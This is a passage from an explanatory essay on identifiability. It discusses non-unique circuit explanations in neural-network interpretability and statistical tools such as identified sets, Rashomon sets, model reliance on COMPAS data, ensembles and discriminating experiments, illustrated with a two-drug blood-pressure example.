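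Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. No other preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Interventions can identify the right circuit. If we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ leaves out $A$ and wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 excludes $\{A\}$ in the same way. Only $\{A, B\}$ remains, and a preference for small circuits would have excluded it.

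If some permitted explanation answers every question correctly, adding more questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. But in a large network, a backup mechanism may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need only help people predict or control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that no single explanation is correct for every purpose. For example, removing the edges of either of Chen and colleagues' circuits, A or B, reduces GPT-2 to guessing, so someone who wants to disable the ability could use either one.

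A circuit's usefulness for one purpose doesn't carry over to others. Suppose an engineer believes a network uses circuit A, so she protects A's edges and compresses the rest. If the network normally relies on something else, its behaviour on other sentences may change. Claims of usefulness also need testing, since an explanation can do well on a benchmark because of something a randomised network would share.

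Others believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that research should find it. Méloux and colleagues' counts don't refute this belief. But people who hold it need evidence that excludes the alternatives before they can justifiably claim to have found the true algorithm, so they have the most reason to care about identifiability.

#### Stricter tests

A natural response is to require explanations to pass stricter tests. The forum post *how far can observation take us* finds that comparing only inputs and outputs isn't enough to choose between circuits, even with inputs far outside the training data. A later post in the series, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that counterfactual tests rule out more candidates than observation or intervention alone, but still leave the circuit's edges non-identifiable.

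Simplicity is another possible criterion. It can eliminate needlessly complicated explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both accurate and minimal. As with choosing the sparsest regression on the tablet data, preferring the simplest explanation requires a justification other than the fit.

#### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should at least state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. For example, someone who swaps activations to locate a mechanism assumes that the swap doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. A large change in the output doesn't test this assumption, because the swap could have caused the change through such a pathway.

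A review of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part and four not at all. Five treated a measure of fit as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so to some extent. The other two made a clear distinction, and both were studies of how such measures fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the figures don't show how common the omission is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. But the two people who classified those papers had only abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't contain the section even if the papers did.

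They propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Readers could then see which alternatives the researchers had excluded by assumption and which by experiment, though this wouldn't make any explanation unique.

#### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

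Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network may have many valid explanations and ask the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they change parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, which gives a new version with the same explanation. They then check whether the original network's activations are more similar to those of the new version or the second network. If the original and second networks work in the same way, each outcome should be about equally likely. Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the new version is always closer.

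They first tested it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to detect whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

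For the task with John and Mary, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of the circuits also found that the two families solve the task differently. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method doesn't reveal what the shared algorithm is. For the language models, it also relies on circuits that earlier researchers found, because using it requires knowing which parts are safe to change. Relying on those circuits is a substantial assumption, given the results of Chen and colleagues. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that link similar activations to equivalent explanations, but the link is weak when an explanation is so general that very different networks can implement it.

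#### Conditions that favour uniqueness

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at a 2026 workshop, trained small networks on Boolean tasks and counted equivalent circuits to study when a network is likely to have only one. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues had also found. Training methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so making a network sparse does not reliably make its explanation unique.

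Networks trained on simpler tasks tended towards a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits, and task complexity was a strong predictor of both. This fits the finding that training on several tasks reduces the number of explanations. These are associations in small networks, and nobody has shown that a complex task guarantees a unique circuit in a large one.

There is also evidence that separately trained networks can arrive at the same solution. Researchers have often studied networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face), and some had reported different algorithms in different networks. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concludes that these networks converge to the same algorithm and geometry across architectures, random seeds and training settings. This supports a general description of how networks solve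 the problem, although any one network could still contain several circuits that fit that description.

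## What can be concluded when several mechanisms fit equally well?

A researcher who can't single out one mechanism may still be able to answer her question. If her purpose is modest enough, any explanation that fits may be sufficient, as some researchers argue for neural networks. For other purposes, she can report what the candidate mechanisms have in common or how widely they differ, and she may be able to collect data that rule some of them out.

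### Reporting only what the data determine

Reporting only the identifiable combinations of parameters requires the fewest assumptions. For the tablet, we can rewrite the model with the sum $s = b_1 + b_2$ as its only coefficient. Readers are unlikely to mistake $s$ for the effect of one drug, because it multiplies the dose of the whole tablet.

Lewbel describes a case where almost nothing is lost when several mechanisms fit equally well. Suppose the average outcome is $g(\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2)$, where $g$ is an unknown increasing function. With $g(z) = e^z$ and coefficients $(1, 2)$, we get the same averages as with $g(z) = e^{z/2}$ and coefficients $(2, 4)$. The data can't determine the size of the coefficients, but under suitable conditions they determine the ratio. They also determine the average outcome at each setting of the inputs and how fast it changes with each input, which is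 usually what people want to know.

Unlike setting $b_2 = 0$ for the tablet, setting $\beta_1 = 1$ is then a harmless normalisation, because it changes none of these quantities.

### The identified set

If we want to know $b_1$ itself, we can report its identified set, which contains every value compatible with the data distribution and the stated assumptions. If we assume that neither drug raises blood pressure, both coefficients are at least zero. Since they add up to 3, $b_1$ can be anywhere in $[0, 3]$. The predicted fall for a patient who takes 2 units of each drug is always 6. For a patient who takes 2 units of the first drug alone, it is $2b_1$, which ranges from 0 to 6.

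The coefficients have to vary together because their sum is fixed at 3. At doses of 2 and 1, the predicted fall is $2b_1 + b_2 = 3 + b_1$, which lies between 3 and 6. If we ignored the sum and let each coefficient vary separately over $[0, 3]$, the range would be 0 to 9. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a set like this an outer region. It contains the identified set but may also contain other values, so it is safe but less informative.

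Economists have developed this approach systematically since Charles Manski's work of the late 1980s. As Molinari describes it, the analyst starts from the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how each changes the set. For the tablet, the steps might be as follows.

| Assumption | $b_1$ | Fall with 2 units of the first drug alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Any number |
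| Neither coefficient is negative | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 |
| The first drug is also at least as strong as the second | 1.5 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| The second drug does nothing | 3 | 6 |

In other problems, the data narrow the range of possible answers even without such assumptions. Suppose that 80% of the patients in a trial return for their final visit, and 60% of those have improved. The share of all patients who improved is then between 48%, if none of the missing patients improved, and 68%, if all of them did. Assuming that the missing patients were no more likely to improve than the others lowers the upper limit to 60%.

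Lewbel mentions working in the opposite direction. We first find assumptions strong enough to give a single value, then drop the least defensible ones and see how far the set expands. If it then includes every possible value, as when we drop $b_2 = 0$ and assume nothing else, the original answer came entirely from the assumption.

### When a constraint is justified

A constraint is justified if evidence from outside the data set supports it and we would accept it even if it did not narrow the answer. Earlier trials showing that neither drug raises blood pressure would justify the non-negative coefficients. Molinari distinguishes assumptions based on theory or knowledge of how the data arose, such as random assignment, from those that researchers make for convenience or to get a precise answer.

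If the constraint is false, we may not be able to tell from the data. Suppose the true coefficients are $(5, -2)$, so the second drug raises blood pressure. Their sum is still 3, and the tablet data are the same as before. We would report that $b_1$ is at most 3 and that 2 units of the first drug alone lower blood pressure by at most 6, when the true fall is 10.

The data can contradict the constraint only if the sum is negative. With true coefficients of $(1, -2)$, the sum is $-1$. No two non-negative numbers add up to $-1$, so the identified set is empty and at least one of our assumptions must be wrong.

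### Confidence regions for identified sets

In a finite sample, we usually have to estimate the ends of the identified set. Suppose one study estimates the lower limit for $b_1$ at 1 and another estimates the upper limit at 3, each with a standard error of 0.2 and with independent errors.

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of an estimate, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the truth in each direction. Here, the worst case is that $b_1$ equals one of the true limits. If it equals the upper limit, the interval can realistically miss it only if the interval's upper end falls too low, because the lower end is about ten standard errors away. We can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end, so the interval extends only 1.64 standard errors beyond each estimated limit, from 0.67 to 3.33.

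This interval contains the true $b_1$ at least 95% of the time, but it contains the whole identified set only about 90% of the time, since either end can fall short. Covering the whole set 95% of the time takes about 1.96 standard errors again, which gives 0.61 to 3.39. *Set coverage and robust policy* (2021) describes a decision problem in which a guarantee of covering only the true value is clearly undesirable. For example, a regulator who wants a policy that is safe for every value in the set can't use a region that omits the most dangerous value, even if it contains the true one.

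Methods designed for identifiable parameters can do much worse when the parameter isn't fully identifiable. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) tests intervals that run between two percentiles of simulated parameter draws. These intervals work when the parameter is identifiable, but in one simulation where it wasn't quite identifiable, the 90% intervals contained the whole identified set only about 66% of the time.

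Using 1.64 standard errors also fails when the true limits are very close together, because an error at either end can then exclude the true value. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) solves this for independent estimates by also calculating an ordinary 95% interval around a weighted average of the two estimated limits, and reporting every value in either interval. In large samples, the combined interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however close the limits are.

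The second interval also helps when the assumptions are false. Suppose the estimated lower limit is 2.3 and the upper limit is 1.7. Extending each limit outward by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval from 1.97 to 2.03, which looks extremely precise only because the limits are in the wrong order. Stoye's method gives 1.72 to 2.28, which avoids the false precision, but if the model is wrong, it isn't clear what we can learn about the drug from this interval.

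### Near-optimal models

The identified set contains only parameter values that match the data distribution exactly. Analysts also come across models that fit slightly worse and offer a very different explanation. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all of them together. For a class of models $\mathcal F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

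$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal F : E[L(f)] \le E[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon\},$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, such as the squared error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

A model can be in the Rashomon set even when the data can rule it out. In the earlier example of two drugs that doctors prescribe separately, the doses have a correlation of 0.99 and the true coefficients are $(3, 0)$. We measure doses and outcomes from their averages and let each dose and the noise have variance 1. The expected squared error is then 1 for the true model and 1.045 for the coefficients $(1.5, 1.5)$, so both are in the Rashomon set with $\epsilon = 0.05$. But with 10,000 patients, the standard error of $b_1$ is about 0.07, so a statistical test would firmly reject $b_1 = 1.5$.

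More data don't remove such models from the set, because $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the analyst chooses, not a sampling error. A reason to keep them is that, if the model class is only an approximation, a 4.5% difference in squared error may reflect how well each model happens to approximate the truth, and another analyst who processed the data differently might have chosen the other model.

#### The range of a variable's importance

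Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an input by scrambling it. They give each patient the value of $X_1$ from another patient, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with } X_1 \text{ scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}.$$

A model reliance of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on $X_1$, and a reliance of 2 means that its loss doubles without $X_1$. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on $X_1$, and if the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on it.

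In the original tablet example, where doses and noise again have variance 1, scrambling the first dose adds an error of $b_1(X_1 - X_1')$, where $X_1'$ is the other patient's dose. This error has variance $2b_1^2$, so the model reliance is $1 + 2b_1^2$. The reliance is 1 for $(0, 3)$, 5.5 for $(1.5, 1.5)$ and 19 for $(3, 0)$, although the three models make identical predictions for everyone who takes the tablet. With non-negative coefficients and no tolerance, the model class reliance is therefore the range from 1 to 19.

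Scrambling creates patients with unequal doses, but the data contain no such patients. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps values of $X_1$ only between patients with the same $X_2$. For the tablet, those patients also have the same $X_1$, so the swap changes nothing and the conditional reliance is 1 for every model. This correctly indicates that the first dose adds no information to the second. The second also adds none to the first, but it doesn't follow that neither drug matters.

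For larger models, one can't check every member of the set. Fisher and colleagues find a lower limit for the model reliance as follows:

1. Choose a weight $\gamma$ and find the smallest value $h$, over the whole class, of the scrambled loss plus $\gamma$ times the ordinary loss.
2. Every model's scrambled loss is then at least $h$ minus $\gamma$ times its ordinary loss. Dividing by the ordinary loss shows that its reliance is at least $h$ divided by that loss, minus $\gamma$.
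3. Models in the Rashomon set have a loss of at most some limit $\ell$, so if $h$ is not negative, their reliance is at least $h/\ell - \gamma$.
4. Search for the $\gamma$ that gives the highest such limit.

A similar search gives an upper limit. For linear models, each minimisation is a quadratic problem that standard methods can solve.

They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They fitted flexible models to the COMPAS scores using the records of 3,373 defendants in Florida, and accepted models whose loss was up to about 10% above that of a reference model.

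| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Race and sex appear to hardly matter in the reference model alone, but other good models rely on them noticeably more. All the good models rely substantially on the second group of inputs. To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that some good model in their class relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. They also point out that prior offences can partly act as a proxy for race.

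#### Finding the whole set

For some kinds of model, algorithms can list almost all of the Rashomon set. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ decision trees of depth 4, which is too many to try them all. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that speeds up the search by quickly building a good tree below each possible split. If even that tree makes the total loss too high, PRAXIS abandons the split.

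On a data set with 5,000 cases and 472 inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while an exact algorithm took nearly 35 hours. PRAXIS can miss a good tree when the quickly built one is poor, but it found more than 98% of the trees on average wherever its results could be compared with the full set. Users can then search the list for trees that also meet another requirement, such as fairness or agreement with a causal hypothesis.

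Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts a collection of models like this when the aim is to understand the data. They think a single model with predictable behaviour might be enough for automating a decision.

A Rashomon set still depends on several choices. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares importance across model classes and questions the common practice of interpreting data through only one. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that importance measures for a Rashomon set can change when the data change slightly.

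The set we calculate from a sample can also leave out models that belong in it. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, prove how far to raise the loss threshold to prevent this. For 90% confidence with a million candidate models and 10,000 cases, their formula adds about 2.8 percentage points to the permitted error rate, plus an allowance for any complexity penalty. In their simulations, uncorrected sets left out necessary models at every sample size.

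Donnelly and colleagues also consider inputs that nobody recorded. In a data set on loan repayment, every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies, but the data lacked other likely predictors, such as income. If we hold the missing inputs fixed, the true relationship becomes a function of the recorded ones, and a high enough loss threshold brings every such function into the Rashomon set. The best tree was 71% accurate. Once they allowed models with 68% accuracy, they could no longer rule out a model that didn't use the risk score.

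### What an ensemble can reveal

Researchers often cannot calculate the identified set or list the Rashomon set, but they can still fit many models from different starting points, or with different equations, and compare those that fit well. Van Aalst and colleagues advise reporting the range of the prediction that matters, such as the response to a planned treatment, instead of the range of the parameters.

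If two models fit equally well but disagree about a prediction, this is strong evidence that the data don't determine the prediction. If all the models agree, this is only weak evidence that the data do determine it, because the models may share an assumption.

In the tablet example, suppose we fit the two coefficients by gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points, with both coefficients between $-0.1$ and 0.1. Each fit moves straight to the nearest point on the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$. The estimates of $b_1$ all end up between 1.4 and 1.6, but only because the starting points were close together. The ensemble predicts a fall of 2.8 to 3.2 for a patient who takes 2 units of the first drug alone, although the identified set allows anything from 0 to 6.

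An ensemble contains only the models we have found, so its range can be narrower than the true range, whereas an outer region can only be too wide. We also cannot treat the share of models that make a prediction as the probability of that prediction, because the share depends on how we drew the starting points.

Starting the models further apart would help with the tablet, but not if they all share a wrong causal structure. In the earlier simulation of a blood pressure drug, any number of regressions that included the collider could estimate that the drug raises blood pressure. van Aalst and colleagues therefore recommend also varying the causal structure wherever it is uncertain. Universal differential equations in an ensemble can also agree because their networks are all too small to represent the alternatives.

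Models must fit equally well and respect everything we know about the system before their disagreement shows that a question is open. A model that disagrees because its training stopped too early isn't a serious candidate.

### Experiments that separate the candidates

The predictions on which good models disagree also suggest what to measure next. In 1967, Box and Hill wrote about discriminating between mechanistic models, and van Aalst and colleagues cite their paper for the idea of looking for conditions where competing models make different predictions.

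For the tablet, the candidates $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ predict falls of $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ at doses $x_1$ and $x_2$, so their predictions differ by $3(x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5. Each patient then increases the log-likelihood of the true candidate relative to the other by, on average, the squared difference divided by 50. The table shows how many patients it takes, on average, to favour the true candidate by a factor of 100.

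| Doses | Difference between predictions | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | No number is enough |
| (2, 1.9) | 0.3 | About 2,560 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 26 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 7 |

Giving patients the first drug alone also lets us estimate $b_1$ when neither candidate is right. If 100 patients take 2 units of it, the standard error of $b_1$ is 0.25, and subtracting $b_1$ from the known sum gives $b_2$. If their blood pressure fell by 10 on average, we would conclude that $b_1 = 5$ and $b_2 = -2$, and reject the assumption that neither drug raises blood pressure.

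Assumptions that all the candidates share are worth testing too. Every model on the line $b_1 + b_2 = 3$ assumes that the drugs' effects add up. If we also give some patients 2 units of the second drug alone, the average falls in the two groups should add up to 6. If each drug did nothing without the other, neither group would show a fall, and we would have to replace the equation instead of choosing among its coefficients. The failed experiments on the 48-parameter signalling model show that new conditions can expose details that every candidate leaves out.

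When nobody can run the experiment, van Aalst and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, which depend on assumptions of their own. For example, a shortage of the second drug might force pharmacies to dispense the first one alone for a few months. Comparing patients before and during the shortage would separate the two effects, provided the shortage didn't also change which patients received treatment.
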